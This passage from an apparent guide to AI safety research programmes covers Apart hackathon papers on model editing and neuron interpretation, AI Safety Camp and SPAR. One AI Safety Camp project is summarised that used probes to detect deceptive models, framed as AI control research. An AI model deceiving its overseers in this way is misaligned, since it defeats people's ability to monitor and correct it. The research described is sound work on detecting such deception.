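| Fine-tuning | 79% | 54% | 25 |
| ROME | 79% | 33% | 46 |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% | 42 |

A weekend team would most likely have left out the first row, which shows the unedited model. Even that model does worse on the new test, probably because the word "English" has just appeared in its input and it tends to repeat recent words. Without this control, a reader would attribute the whole 46-point drop to ROME. If the two effects simply add up, subtracting the unedited model's 20-point drop leaves about 26 points for ROME, 22 for MEMIT and 5 for fine-tuning. MEMIT did best of the three on the old test, but fine-tuning does best on the new one. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues don't recommend fine-tuning on this basis, because it performs worse in other ways, such as recognising the edited fact when someone rephrases it.

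They also added a second measure, since a pass rate that compares only two words can miss a good deal. Suppose that before an edit a model completes some prompt with "Paris" at a probability of 0.6, "Rome" at 0.1, "Vatican" at 0.1 and everything else at 0.2. After the edit, "Paris" falls to 0.4, "Vatican" rises to 0.3 and the rest stay put. The model still passes, because "Paris" beats "Rome", yet the edit has plainly leaked into a related idea. The new measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities of all words before the edit, P, with those after it, P\*:

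divergence = Σ P(w) × log(P(w) / P\*(w))

For these invented numbers, the divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3), or about 0.13. It would be zero if the edit had changed nothing. On GPT-J, the average divergence was about 5 times as large on the new test as on the old one for ROME and 11 times as large for MEMIT, but only 1.6 times as large for fine-tuning.

The team came up with the example and the idea for the test during the weekend. Over the following months, they added two more models, a second editing method, the unedited control, the second measure and confidence intervals. They set aside the hackathon report's question about logical inferences to concentrate on side effects. The paper's five authors were two of the three original members, Esben Kran of Apart and two academic researchers, and they thanked Neel Nanda for his comments. The paper appeared in 2023 at ACL,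 a leading conference on computational linguistics.

*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) identifies a deeper problem with tests of this kind that mark a model against a fixed answer key. In its experiment, an unedited eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model answered 2,000 questions from another popular benchmark, and a second language model judged that only about 33% of the answers agreed with the key. Results on a dataset from ROME's developers were broadly similar. If a model didn't know an answer before an edit, a wrong answer afterwards is little evidence that the edit did damage. This problem seems to apply to the pass rates in the table, where unedited GPT-J already fails 17% of the original questions, but much less to the divergence, which compares the model before and after editing. The divergence therefore probably deserves more weight than the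 creators of CounterFact+ gave it.

### From single neurons to a whole model

Alex Foote's weekend program trimmed a text to the shortest fragment that still activated a given neuron. The first paper to grow out of it, *N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), came out in April 2023, about five months after the hackathon. Its method first deletes everything after the word to which the neuron responds most strongly, for the same reason Nanda had given as a judge. In its funding request, Apart traces the paper to the hackathon and says that it appeared at ICLR 2023. Apart lists it as a workshop paper, which usually means a lighter review than in a conference's main track.

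The full method, Neuron to Graph, takes the 20 training texts that activate a neuron most and uses half of them to build a description of the neuron. For each text, it starts with only the word that has the highest activation, then restores the preceding words one at a time until the activation is at least half its original level. Next it hides each remaining word in turn and measures how much the activation falls. If the neuron's activation is 2.0 and hiding one word reduces it to 0.4, that word's importance is 1 − 0.4/2.0 = 0.8, above the paper's threshold of 0.75, so the method keeps it. Words below the threshold become blanks that any word can fill. Another language model suggests substitutes for the important words, and the method merges all the resulting patterns into a graph. One graph describes a neuron that responds to "except" when it follows any of a few particular words.

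The graph was the main addition after the weekend, because it predicts where a neuron will fire. A researcher can run it on the ten texts held back earlier and compare its predictions with the neuron's actual firings. Foote had illustrated his original program with two case studies, which were persuasive but didn't show how well it worked on the thousands of neurons he hadn't picked. The paper tested 50 random neurons in each of a model's six layers. In the first layer, the graphs caught 85% of the words on which the neurons fired, and 74% of the firings they predicted were real. In the last layer, those figures fell to 67% and 45%. Later layers tend to respond to abstract ideas, and a method that matches exact words works poorly on those.

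A longer version, *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), followed in May. Foote and colleagues compared the graphs with two simpler methods, one of which just looks up the words that activated the neuron before, and found that the graphs predicted firing better. They also built a graph for each of the model's 18,432 neurons in about 48 hours on a single modest GPU. They acknowledge two limits to these results. The test texts all activate the neuron strongly, and the model has an unusual design that makes its neurons easier to interpret than those of an ordinary transformer.

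OpenAI's researchers were already using GPT-4 to write explanations of neurons in 2023. Foote and colleagues argued that a program can search or compare graphs more easily than sentences. That is true, but sentences can express abstract ideas, which the graphs captured least well. Interpretability researchers have since largely moved on from single neurons, and most of this work now uses language models to label the features of sparse autoencoders. Testing a description by its predictions, on examples that weren't used to write it, is as useful for these labels as it was for descriptions of neurons.

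### A feature-steering paper from 2025

By 2025 Apart's researchers were working on larger models with tools that other people had already trained. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues, 2025) studied preference training, in which developers train a model to favour whichever of two answers people or other models preferred. This changes parameters throughout the model, so it is hard to tell what the model has learned. The team kept the model's own parameters fixed and trained a small adapter that could only turn sparse autoencoder features up or down at one layer. Since most features have a readable label, the researchers could look up what the adapter had learned to change.

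The adapter had mostly learned about style. In Google's Gemma 2 model with two billion parameters, the share of active features that represent formatting and punctuation rose to about 2.5 times its former level, while the share for ideas such as honesty and safety fell by 44%. To find out which change mattered, the team switched off the adapter's control over each group and measured the loss, which falls as the model learns to favour the preferred answers. Switching off control over the style features raised the loss from 2.58 to 5.12, compared with 2.63 for the honesty and safety features. The nine-billion-parameter model showed a smaller difference in the same direction. The exact sizes are somewhat uncertain because a language model sorted the features into groups, and its labels matched human labels only moderately well.

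The results for the larger model expose a more serious difficulty.

| Gemma 2, nine billion parameters | Preference loss | Maths score |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 6.09 | 75.7% |
| Ordinary preference training | 2.74 | 77.8% |
| Feature adapter | 2.46 | 0.0% |
| Feature adapter without style features | 2.62 | 18.6% |

The adapter did slightly better than ordinary training at favouring the preferred answers, but it wrecked the model's arithmetic. The model's written answers also got worse, and their win rate against a reference model's answers fell from 35% to 0.2%. Ferrao and colleagues offer the adapter as a tool for diagnosing training, not replacing it, and argue that it reveals what preference training rewards. It does show that style alone can largely satisfy the training objective. But ordinary training reached a similar loss and kept the arithmetic intact, so it must have arrived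 at a rather different solution. The adapter is therefore weaker evidence about what happens inside a normally trained model.

Ilija Lichkovski, one of the four authors, announced in *Mechinterp Spotlight* (2025) that the mechanistic interpretability workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted the paper as a spotlight. Apart lists a spotlight at the same workshop among its 2025 achievements, almost certainly for the same paper, since another author, Clement Neo, works at Apart. It is less clear whether the project began at a hackathon. Lichkovski belongs to the Groningen group that hosted a site for Apart's November 2024 event, where teams also steered features, but working on the same subject is not evidence that the project began there. The paper is better used as an example of what Apart's researchers now produce than as a third hackathon success.

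### What Apart's 22 papers count

Apart reported 22 peer-reviewed papers, 485 hackathon reports and 105 fellows as of November 2025. The ratio of papers to reports, 4.5%, is not the chance that a hackathon report becomes a paper, because partnered fellowships produce papers on topics that never went through a hackathon, and teams from recent events have had little time to publish. It is also unclear what counts as peer-reviewed. At the end of 2023, Apart counted workshop and main conference papers together, even though workshops and main conferences differ a good deal in how hard they are to get into.

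The total also covers far more than interpretability. Apart Research explained during its 2025 fundraising campaign that most of its earliest papers concerned mechanistic interpretability because its research director at the time favoured the subject. Its more recent work has been on evaluating models and on "dark patterns", the manipulative tricks that chatbots can pick up. A funder who wants only interpretability papers would have to ask for a list and sort it by hand.

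Around January 2026, Apart Research still gave its total number of papers as 22, though its count of participants had risen from over 5,000 to over 6,000. It may not have updated the paper count. Papers also come out months after the events that led to them, so dividing the latest paper count by the latest participant count will make a growing programme look less productive than it is.

The figures for fellows should be read with the same caution. Only 45 hackathon participants entered the Studio between December 2024 and November 2025, so at least 60 of the 105 fellows seem to have arrived by another route, most likely before the Studio existed. A few people may also account for a large share of the papers. Apart credits five papers to Philip Quirke, who has studied how transformers add numbers and had no AI experience when he joined. If all five are among the 22, he contributed to nearly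 a quarter of the total. Around the end of 2023, ten of Apart's first 24 fellows had completed their research, with three papers accepted and five under review. Some of the other fourteen were presumably still working on theirs.

Tracing a result back to a weekend hackathon can be difficult even when Apart was clearly involved. *Apart Research*, a topic page on the forum LessWrong (Kran, habryka and Hoelscher-Obermaier), includes "We Found An Neuron in GPT-2", a popular post by Joseph Miller and Clement Neo. The page collects anything by Apart's researchers or about Apart, so a listing doesn't establish that the work began at a hackathon. The best evidence is a line in the paper itself, like the one in the acknowledgements of the editing paper. Organisers could save future evaluators a lot of trouble by asking every team to include one.

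Apart Research argues that the people it supports would be less likely to turn a hackathon project into a publishable paper without its help. This is plausible for a beginner with a full-time job. But Apart supports the projects it thinks are best, and those teams were probably the most likely to continue anyway. It would be fairer to compare them with the teams that just missed an invitation to the Studio, whose projects must have been nearly as good, by counting how many in each group published within a year or two.

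### What the two hackathon successes had in common

Both 2022 teams asked a narrow question that they could answer with a single number, and neither needed a large model or a new theory. The editing team measured how far the pass rate fell when the prompt mentioned the edit, and Foote measured how often his graphs predicted a neuron correctly. Each team left the weekend with an example that convinced people who saw it, and spent most of the later work finding out how far the example generalised.

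Both also had help from experienced people outside the original team. Nanda advised one project and co-wrote the other, and academic researchers in Edinburgh and Oxford worked on both. The projects got this help partly because their first results were good, so the advice alone doesn't explain why they became papers. Nanda and Kran had picked these entries as winners, and Nanda offered Foote his help because he liked the work. Teams with less interesting first results got less of his attention. Kran also co-wrote both papers, and Hoelscher-Obermaier had become Apart's co-director by the end of 2023, so these were partly Apart's own research projects, not just the work of competition entrants.

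Above all, we know about these cases because they succeeded. Apart Research's list of other entries from that weekend includes "How to find the minimum of a list" and "Algorithmic bit-wise boolean task on a transformer", which sound at least as narrow as the two that became well-known papers. If many narrow projects never led to a paper, then narrowness doesn't guarantee one, even though a good project needs it. To find out, someone would have to follow up all 25 entries and record whether each team had an adviser, how long it kept working and what it published. With so few teams, one person could do this in a week or two.

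The two projects are poor evidence for the Studio as well, since they finished well over a year before Apart introduced it. They also predate today's coding agents. A coding agent might take a day or two to repeat an experiment on two more models or compute confidence intervals for every result, so a team starting now could reasonably hope to finish in less than six months. Deciding to test an unedited model alongside the edited ones would be no easier, and without that test the editing paper would have greatly overstated its main result.

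A team that Apart turns down can still do most of this alone. It can choose the one measurement that would answer its question, repeat that measurement on an unmodified model, and send the result to a researcher whose method it has tested. But it will not have anyone to set deadlines and keep four people with jobs working together for several months.

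## Running part-time team projects without established mentors

AI Safety Camp gives each team three months of regular meetings and a project lead responsible for keeping the project moving, which teams working alone after a hackathon tend to lack. The project lead proposes the research question, picks the team and does part of the work. The camp runs online from January to April each year. Interpretability makes up only a small part of the programme, which also hosts campaigning and policy projects.

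### From proposal to final talk

Prospective project leads apply to AI Safety Camp the autumn before it runs. For the 10th edition, in 2025, they had to submit a proposal by 22 September 2024. *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp* required some research experience, such as a year of a PhD or an earlier safety programme, but let applicants build on somebody else's idea if they cited it. Everyone who applied on time got at least one call with an organiser and had until 20 October to improve the proposal, and the organisers judged only the improved version. A second *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp*, for the 11th edition, kept nearly the same rules but limited each person to two proposals.

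Leads have to explain how their project would make AI safer if it succeeded, and show that a remote team could do it in three months. The organisers also consider what harm the project could do, and reject projects that they expect to advance AI's capabilities more than its safety. They judge whether the lead has the skill and time to see the project through, because they will help the lead recruit a team of strangers.

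This screening seems to have become stricter. For the 9th edition, the organisers rejected about a fifth of the proposals outside the campaign to stop or pause AI. For the 11th, AI Safety Camp told donors that Robert Kralisch, who screens the research projects, had rejected 12 of 31 (39%). The organisers of the 9th were volunteers with little time, which may explain part of the difference. Giving individual feedback on proposals is the camp's biggest bottleneck, according to *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*.

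Around the start of November, the camp publishes the accepted plans and opens applications to join the teams. In its template, AI Safety Camp tells leads to write their plans with a potential applicant in mind. People can apply to any number of projects but join only one. In earlier years, some people joined two teams and usually dropped out of one, as an organiser explained under *AI Safety Camp 10*.

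Leads write their own questions for applicants, interview the promising ones and choose a team by late December. The organisers used to review these applications themselves, which took more of their time than any other task, and they were often unsure who would suit a project that needed particular skills. A lead who needs somebody to train sparse autoencoders can ask about that in the interview.

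The teams start with an opening weekend in January, then meet weekly and arrange the rest of their hours themselves. Leads and members promise at least 10 hours a week, or about 130 hours each over the programme. In late April the teams give 10-minute public talks. Some teams write up their results afterwards, and some carry on working together, although the organisers advise people not to commit at the start to anything beyond April.

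### Why the camp does without mentors

Experienced researchers have little time to supervise newcomers. Two organisers ran the 9th edition of AI Safety Camp by themselves for 159 participants. The camp would have needed about 92 mentors to match the ratio of mentors to fellows that MATS (2025) reported for its summer cohort.

Linda Linsefors, who started the camp, has argued that MATS takes the best-known mentors and the strongest applicants, which leaves out dozens of people who could guide research and hundreds who would benefit from guidance. The camp finds such guides through its open call for leads. She says leading is easier than mentoring for someone with modest experience, because a lead has to plan one project and carry it out with the team, while a mentor has to help a newcomer develop as a researcher. Leads put in more hours than most mentors, and in return they get help with a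 project they already wanted to do.

That is a reasonable exchange, but it leaves the hardest part of research, choosing the question, to somebody who may not have done it often. The camp's main safeguard is the feedback in September and October, which comes before the team has run any experiments. If the team discovers in February that the plan is flawed, it has no experienced researcher to turn to unless the lead knows one.

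A few leads are established researchers. In 2025 Abram Demski, who works on the theory of AI agents, gave a talk most weeks and met each member of his team individually. His team effectively had a mentor, so the camp's overall results do not show what inexperienced leads can achieve.

### How many projects are about interpretability

| Edition | Projects opened | Projects with a published summary or talk | Interpretability projects |
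|---|---|---|---|
| 8th (2023) | 14 | 12 | None |
| 9th (2024) | 29 | 25–30 | About 6–11 |
| 10th (2025) | 32 | 27 | 5, plus 2 closely related |
| 11th (2026) | 27 | Not counted | 3 |

The count for the 8th edition comes from *Apply to lead a project during the next virtual AI Safety Camp*. One team in that edition discussed how to design AI systems that would be easy to interpret, but none studied the internals of an existing model. The figures for the 9th edition are estimates based on the programme in *AI Safety Camp final presentations*, which had five blocks of five or six talks. One block was on mechanistic interpretability, and another was shared between interpretability and evaluations.

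AI Safety Camp received 405 applications for its 10th edition, 65% more than the year before, while the number of projects rose by only 19%. There were nearly 13 applications per project. People can apply to several projects, so their chance of getting into the camp may be better than one in 13, but those who only want to do interpretability have few teams to choose from.

AI Safety Camp's *11th edition* listed 27 public projects. One interpretability team set out to find signs in a model's activations of how far ahead the model is planning. Another, led by Adrians Skapars, planned to find out when probes fail on new data or on inputs designed to fool them. Skapars told applicants they needed almost no background knowledge beyond Python and a basic understanding of transformers. Comparing thousands of attribution graphs by hand would take far too long, so Konstantinos Krampis proposed using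 AI agents to collect and compare them. These graphs map the features that influenced one another as a model produced a particular answer.

The organisers of AI Safety Camp plan a 12th edition. Ellen was raising money for it in January 2026 (*12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*), and the organisers told donors they would examine the assumptions behind research proposals more rigorously. If the dates follow the usual pattern, applications to join a team will open around the start of November 2026.

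### What the interpretability teams produced in 2025

The camp published the 10th edition's results on 5 September 2025, according to LessWrong's *AI Safety Camp* topic page. The teams wrote the summaries themselves. The last two projects in the table below also dealt with interpretability, though the camp did not list them under that heading.

| Project | People listed | What the team produced | Main result |
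|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs | 4 | Paper, submitted to the AAAI conference | Models differ greatly in how much they rely on punctuation |
| Mechanistic Interpretability via Learning Differential Equations | 23 | Interim report | One pattern that resembles calculating a derivative |
| Towards Understanding Features | 10 | Mostly individual studies | Summary gives the questions but no findings |
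| Towards Ambitious Mechanistic Interpretability II | 7 | Paper on planning; experiments on sparse autoencoder errors | One small model often writes code without planning ahead |
| Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Control | 4 | Workshop submission; a grant of computing time | Probes detect deception about as well as a language model does |
| Leveraging Neuroscience for AI Safety | 5 | Early results | Small correlations between brain signals and GPT-2's activations |
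| Evaluating LLM Safety in a Multilingual World | 7 | Survey paper | Overview of ways to detect and edit concepts inside a model |

Four of the seven teams wrote a paper or submitted work to a workshop. That is respectable for three months of part-time work, but while a submission shows that a team finished something, it doesn't show that reviewers thought the work was good.

Large teams did not do obviously better. At 130 hours each, the 23 people on the differential equations project could have put in about 3,000 hours, against 520 for a team of four. They studied transformers that predict the next number in a series. These should be easier to interpret than language transformers because the researchers know the equation that generates the numbers. The team built several tools and reported, as a preliminary result, a pattern similar to a numerical derivative (roughly the difference between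 successive values divided by the time between them). Both four-person teams, by contrast, submitted something. Seven projects are too few to establish a rule, and the larger team may have taken on a harder problem, but coordinating 23 part-time volunteers must have taken a good part of the lead's week.

The AI control team is a good example of how to narrow a project. AI control is the study of how to use a model safely even if the model is trying to cause harm, and experiments in it need a lot of software. Instead of building that first, the four members spent about six weeks testing whether simple probes could detect deception. The probes did about as well as a language model acting as judge. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported a similar result in a paper around the same time, which gives the finding some independent support but makes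 the team's work less novel. The team spent the next two months comparing types of probe and checking whether the results depended on how it had filtered its data.

### Punctuation in three models

Sonakshi Chauhan, Kwan Kiu Choy, Samuel Nellessen and Maheep Chaudhary investigated where language models store information while processing a sentence. A full stop carries little meaning of its own, so a model might use its position to store a summary of the preceding words, and attention heads in later layers could then retrieve that summary.

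The team tested this by intervening in the models, as in the patching experiment with the Colosseum and the Louvre, to find the layers, if any, where each model depends on punctuation. GPT-2 relied heavily on punctuation across several layers. A DeepSeek model did so in only one layer, and Google's Gemma in none.

The members also ran layer-swapping experiments on statements containing "if" or "all" to find out whether a model summarises part of a sentence early and reuses that summary, or keeps the subject, adjectives and punctuation separate as it reasons. If a model has already summarised the subject by layer 5, changing the activations at the subject's position after that layer should make little difference. The models again behaved very differently from one another.

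A weekend team that had tested only GPT-2 could easily have claimed that language models store information in punctuation. Testing two more models showed that this claim was too broad, which was a good use of the extra weeks. The experiment doesn't show why the models differ. GPT-2 is much older than the other two, and all three differ in training data and design, so any of these could be the cause. A researcher could narrow it down by comparing models from one family that differ only in size.

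### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Alice Rigg's team studied the part of a model's activity that sparse autoencoders fail to capture. The features never add up exactly to the original activations:

activations = sum of active features + error

The team used ready-made sparse autoencoders called Gemma Scope to study how Google's Gemma 2 makes a verb agree with a distant subject. In "The keys that the man carries are", for instance, the verb has to match "keys" even though "man" is closer. Researchers often describe a circuit using only the features the autoencoders find, which is safe only if the error, the part of the model's activations that the autoencoders fail to reconstruct, contains nothing important.

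When the team removed the errors from the circuit, the model could no longer do the task. The team then left the errors out but restored a narrow group of features in the later middle layers to their normal values, and performance recovered completely. So the errors matter, apparently because the model uses them to compute those features.

The team suggested that this may happen because some features are spread across several layers. A sparse autoencoder that covers only one layer would then miss a half-finished feature and leave it in the error. To test this, the researchers tried to train a crosscoder, a similar network that reads several layers at once, but they got stuck and proposed a smaller experiment for somebody else to try. Separately, they trained probes on the errors to look for combinations of simpler features, but the results were inconclusive.

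The recovery is also weaker evidence about the errors than it first appears. If the restored features come just before the model selects a verb, restoring them would repair almost any earlier damage. A useful control would be to damage something else in the early layers by a similar amount and check whether restoring the same features repairs that too. An experienced mentor might well have asked for this control in March. The team still deserves credit for calling its explanation a hypothesis and publishing what didn't work.

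Other work from the project became the paper on planning. The paper defines planning as choosing a later word in advance and writing towards it, and improvising as choosing each word as it comes. The researchers developed a partly automated way to tell the two apart and applied it to a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model writing short Python programs. The model often improvised, even on tasks where earlier work had found planning in other models. The version trained to follow instructions planned in a narrower and more refined way than the base version, which suggests that this training adjusted an existing ability. As with the punctuation paper, the main lesson is that findings about one model may not hold for another.

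### The dispute over quality

The argument over the camp's quality became public in January 2024, when its organisers announced that they might have to close it for lack of money. One commenter saw a more than 30% chance that funders had a good reason for declining, and had heard from colleagues that the camp used to be good but saw no particular reason to believe it still was. Another critic pointed to the small number of papers. A defender replied that the list had only eight since 2018, so publications had been rare even when the camp had a good reputation.

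Doubts continued the following year. Austin Chen gave the 11th edition a small donation but told AI Safety Camp in a comment that he was confused about why others were not more enthusiastic. He wondered whether quality had fallen, as someone he called Oli had claimed. He was also uneasy about the projects to stop or pause AI. Those projects have their own organiser and little bearing on the interpretability teams.

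A funder's refusal is fairly weak evidence against the camp. The organisers said they had not applied to Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety, for its regular programmes because the camp didn't fit them, although Open Philanthropy had turned down a short emergency application in 2023. One evaluator who considered the camp for two other funders told the organisers he had been too busy to look closely, and guessed that most of the projects would not interest him much. That is a real criticism, but only a first impression. The Survival and Flourishing Fund later agreed to match donations, so at least one large funder thought the camp worth supporting.

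Defenders say the camp reaches people MATS could not have served, because some cannot leave a job or a degree and others do not yet have enough experience to get in. Tristan Williams, who led a project in the 9th edition, doubted that he had the experience to lead one at SPAR, where experienced researchers supervise the projects. The camp accepted him largely because of his idea, and two members of his team then moved into AI safety. Linsefors adds that some participants later get into MATS. That supports the claim that the camp finds capable people early, though they might have got into MATS without it.

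Apollo Research is the defenders' best example. Six of the camp's alumni have worked there, two of them as co-founders. One of these alumni, Lucius Bushnaq, joined the 6th edition in 2022 and studied how neural networks divide into modules. That project received $125,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund and influenced Apollo's later interpretability research. In early 2024, he estimated that four of the six people on Apollo's interpretability team had attended a camp. He thinks he might never have become a safety researcher without the camp.

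But in the 6th edition, established mentors proposed the projects. Leads have proposed them since the 8th edition, in 2023. Apollo opened that year, so its founders almost certainly attended earlier. Their careers are good evidence that a part-time online project can start somebody in interpretability, but little evidence about projects without established mentors. After a quick look at the plans for 2024, Bushnaq was surprised that they seemed no worse on average than those of his own year.

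The 2025 results are a better test, and they do not support the suspicion that standards have collapsed. The punctuation and planning papers addressed clear questions and compared several models or versions. However, three of the seven teams had only preliminary results or reported no findings, and the work on sparse autoencoder errors lacked a control that a good supervisor would probably have requested. The standard looks uneven, as one would expect if leads choose their own questions and the organisers accept most of the plans. Nobody in the dispute seems to have graded a sample of the projects without knowing which programme they came from, so both sides are relying mostly on reputation.

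Chris Leong, who took part in 2020 and later led a project on AI advisers, values the camp highly but wants it to filter projects more. The organisers treat participants as adults who can judge a published plan for themselves. Leong thinks this expects too much of people new to the field. Linsefors replied that every project already needs a sensible account of how it would reduce risk. For interpretability, Leong's argument seems stronger, because a beginner can tell whether a plan is clear and whether the lead is pleasant to work with, but not whether the research question has already been answered.

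Linsefors says most of the camp's value lies in what people learn, which a count of papers doesn't measure. One participant in an earlier edition regretted joining because they would have learned more by spending the time in other ways.

### How a project fails

About one project in seven is missing from the published summaries, including two of the 14 projects in the 8th edition and five of the 32 in the 10th. Some of these may have merged with other projects or not sent anything in, so the failure rate could be lower. It could also be higher, because projects that produced very little can still appear in the summaries.

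The most damaging problem is a lead who doesn't have enough time for the project. In the 8th edition, the lead of a project on using language models to help people think fell ill at the start and often had to put other commitments first. The 11 other members still produced several small tools and essays because individuals took charge of separate pieces of work. An interpretability team that depends on one person's code would find it harder to work this way. If the lead cancels two weekly meetings in a row, the members should agree who will run the next one.

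Teams also lose members. If two people leave a team of five who each work 10 hours a week, the remaining three have 30 hours a week for a plan designed for 50. The lead then has to drop part of the plan, preferably within days. It helps to give each member a question that would still be worth answering if the others left, as the American half of Towards Understanding Features did in 2025, but such a team may end up with several unfinished studies and no joint result.

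A question that is too large is harder to recognise, because everyone can stay busy and interested throughout. A team in the 8th edition set out to study variations on an algorithm that limits how hard an AI system pursues its goal, but spent most of its time discussing the foundations of agency. In interpretability, the usual sign is that a team is still building tools in March and has not measured anything. The camp advises ambitious leads to choose a smaller goal within the project, and the deception probes are one example of such a goal. Before accepting a place, an applicant should ask the lead which experiment the team will finish by mid-February and what it will do if that experiment fails.

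## Pairing part-time newcomers with research mentors

The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) lasts about as long as AI Safety Camp, but an experienced researcher proposes and supervises each project. Newcomers therefore don't have to choose a research question before they know the field. The drawback is that SPAR, which has grown very quickly, must keep finding good mentors to grow.

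### From a mentor's proposal to Demo Day

SPAR has mentors apply first and asks for about as much research experience as a late-stage PhD student or a MATS scholar has, according to its *Work with promising talent to advance your research agenda*. Senior researchers may propose anything within SPAR's subjects, while junior graduate students and MATS scholars must stay close to their existing work. The project must fit in three months, and the mentor must explain how it would reduce catastrophic risks from AI.

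Newcomers then apply to individual projects rather than to the programme as a whole. Mentors write their own questions and can take several mentees or none. The odds vary widely between projects. According to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, the most popular project in autumn 2025 received 249 applications and the least popular received five. Of the people who applied to one or two projects, 13% got a place, compared with 20% of those who applied to three to five and 33% of those who applied to six to ten.

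Further applications seem to help, but with diminishing returns. If applications succeeded independently and had the same chance within each group, those figures would imply a success rate of about 9% per application for people who sent one or two and 5% for people who sent eight. The people who sent eight may have been keener or better qualified, so adding six careless applications probably wouldn't raise someone's chance to 33%.

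| Stage (spring 2026) | Mentor | Mentees | SPAR's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals, November–December | Writes the project plan | | Choose the mentors |
| Applications, December–February | Sets questions and picks the team | Apply to one or more projects | Advertise projects and handle administration |
| Research, February–May | Supervises for 2–10 hours a week | Work 5–20 hours a week each | Collect reports and fund expenses |
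| Demo Day, at the end | May keep working with the team | Present a poster or short talk | Run the event and award prizes |

Projects can apply for up to $30,000 for computing and other research expenses. *Mentor*, a notice for the autumn 2025 round, required midterm and final reports but made the poster session optional.

The round ends with a public online Demo Day. Topaz, rebecca_baron and Covarrubias (2025), in *Register for SPAR Demo Day on Saturday, Dec 13*, announced 90 minutes of posters, an hour of short talks and a careers fair. SPAR's participants had half an hour at the fair before the public came in. For a newcomer, that time with employers may be worth more than the prizes, which totalled $7,000 in 2025.

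### The first round, in 2023

BASIS, a student group at Berkeley, ran the first round of its research programme in spring 2023. The group's retrospective, *Supervised Program for Alignment Research* (2023), credits a similar programme at Stanford with the name and many of the materials. Student groups elsewhere had tried to run research projects but lacked organisers and mentors. BASIS thought one team could handle the administration for several universities, and that graduate students and MATS scholars could supervise undergraduates even if MATS wanted better-known mentors. Four of the 11 projects in the first round had a supervisor from MATS.

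The mentors accepted 38 of 96 applicants, including half of those from Berkeley and a third of the rest. The mentors saw the Berkeley applications first, so the difference doesn't show that the Berkeley students were stronger.

BASIS reported several organisational problems. The organisers began planning about a month before the semester, and one of them expected three to five projects. One person then did most of the work, and spent much of the time passing emails between applicants and mentors. Students had about a week to apply. The group had not asked for funding, partly because similar student programmes had failed to get any, so it could not immediately reimburse participants for computing costs.

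The organisers also did little to oversee the projects during the semester, which saved them time but made it harder to notice when a project was going off track. The Oxford group whose programme had partly inspired SPAR was more active and assigned tasks to its teams. BASIS wanted to follow projects more closely in future, though not necessarily to that extent.

Groups at Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford ran the next stage together. They had to take applications in two waves because their universities' terms began at different times, as SPAR's *Supervised Program for Alignment Research* explains. Kairos, a non-profit founded in 2024 to bring people into AI safety, took over from the spring 2025 round, according to agucova (2024), in *Apply to be a mentor in SPAR!*

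### From 38 mentees to several hundred

| Round | Projects | Mentees | Mentees per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | 11 | 38 | 3.5 |
| Spring 2025 | 43 | About 165 | 3.8 |
| Autumn 2025 | 80 | 309 | 3.9 |
| Spring 2026 | 137 on offer | Not stated | |
| Autumn 2026 | Not stated | Over 500 expected | |

The spring 2025 figures are counts of the projects and names on the Demo Day page of SPAR (2025). Twelve people worked on more than one project. The mentee count agrees with the invitation from SPAR (2025), which listed more than 160 researchers, though it gave the number of projects as both "45+" and "40+".

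The figures for autumn 2025 come from Kairos's profile on a jobs site. According to the profile, the mentees lived in 55 countries. SPAR (2025) had expected to accept just over 200 mentees. The number of projects is less certain, because Topaz and colleagues advertised more than 90 for that round's Demo Day. SPAR later described spring 2026 as about 50% larger than autumn 2025, which fits 90 projects better than 80.

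Spring 2026 is not directly comparable with the earlier rounds because its 137 projects were those on offer before mentees received their decisions, and a mentor who found nobody suitable could still drop out. The list also contains fewer mentors than projects; one policy researcher, Charles Martinet, offered six.

Applications have risen even faster. Kairos (2026) reported 6,000, apparently for the autumn 2026 round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 mentees. If each application came from a different person, SPAR would accept about one applicant in twelve with 500 places, compared with two in five in 2023. Kairos thought many of the additional applications were weaker, but that the number of good ones had also risen. It also said SPAR was five times as large as when Kairos took it over. Kairos was probably comparing the new round with one before spring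 2025, since 500 mentees is only about three times the spring 2025 figure.

### Whether supervision has kept up

SPAR grew by adding projects, and the average team stayed about the same size until autumn 2025. The median team in spring 2025 had three mentees, so a mentor who spent 2 to 10 hours a week on supervision had between 40 minutes and 3 hours 20 minutes a week for each. At the low end, the mentor might hold one team meeting and read a few messages, but would have little time to check anyone's code.

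Some teams were much larger. One project, on how groups of people and AI systems might hold to common values, had two mentors for 24 mentees. Even if both mentors worked the full 10 hours, they would have had 50 minutes for each mentee. None of the interpretability projects had more than six mentees, so this was mostly a problem elsewhere in the programme.

SPAR said it had not lowered its admission standard for mentors in spring 2026. That may well be true, but the average mentor could still have become less experienced if most of the new mentors only just met the standard. The field has also produced more people who meet it, partly through MATS and SPAR itself. Ten of the 41 mentors from spring 2025 offered projects again a year later, so most of the spring 2026 mentors had not supervised in that earlier round.

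At least five people who were SPAR mentees in spring 2025 offered projects as mentors a year later. One of them, Xavier Poncini, had worked on making a toy language model fully sparse, meaning only a few of its parts would be active at once. In 2026 he offered his own interpretability project from Simplex, a research organisation. This is encouraging for mentees who hope to continue in research, though some of the five may have been experienced researchers before they joined SPAR. It also means that some mentors may never have supervised anyone before, and even a good researcher can be poor at noticing that a beginner has been stuck for two weeks.

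Kairos had three staff in January 2026, and they also supported university groups. SPAR requires regular written reports, which staff can use to find projects in trouble, but three people could hardly have read them closely for more than a hundred projects. BASIS had noticed the same weakness in 2023, on a much smaller scale. Kairos had grown to 12 people by the time of its 2026 announcement and planned to hire research managers to help newer mentors. Those managers could make the programme safer for beginners if they contact teams early, because the midterm report comes about seven weeks into a 13-week project.

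### Interpretability projects in spring 2026

SPAR's announcement for spring 2026 listed 18 projects on mechanistic interpretability. The full list of 137 projects on its website has 19 with that label, or 14%. Seven of those have no other label, and the rest combine interpretability with subjects such as AI control or evaluations.

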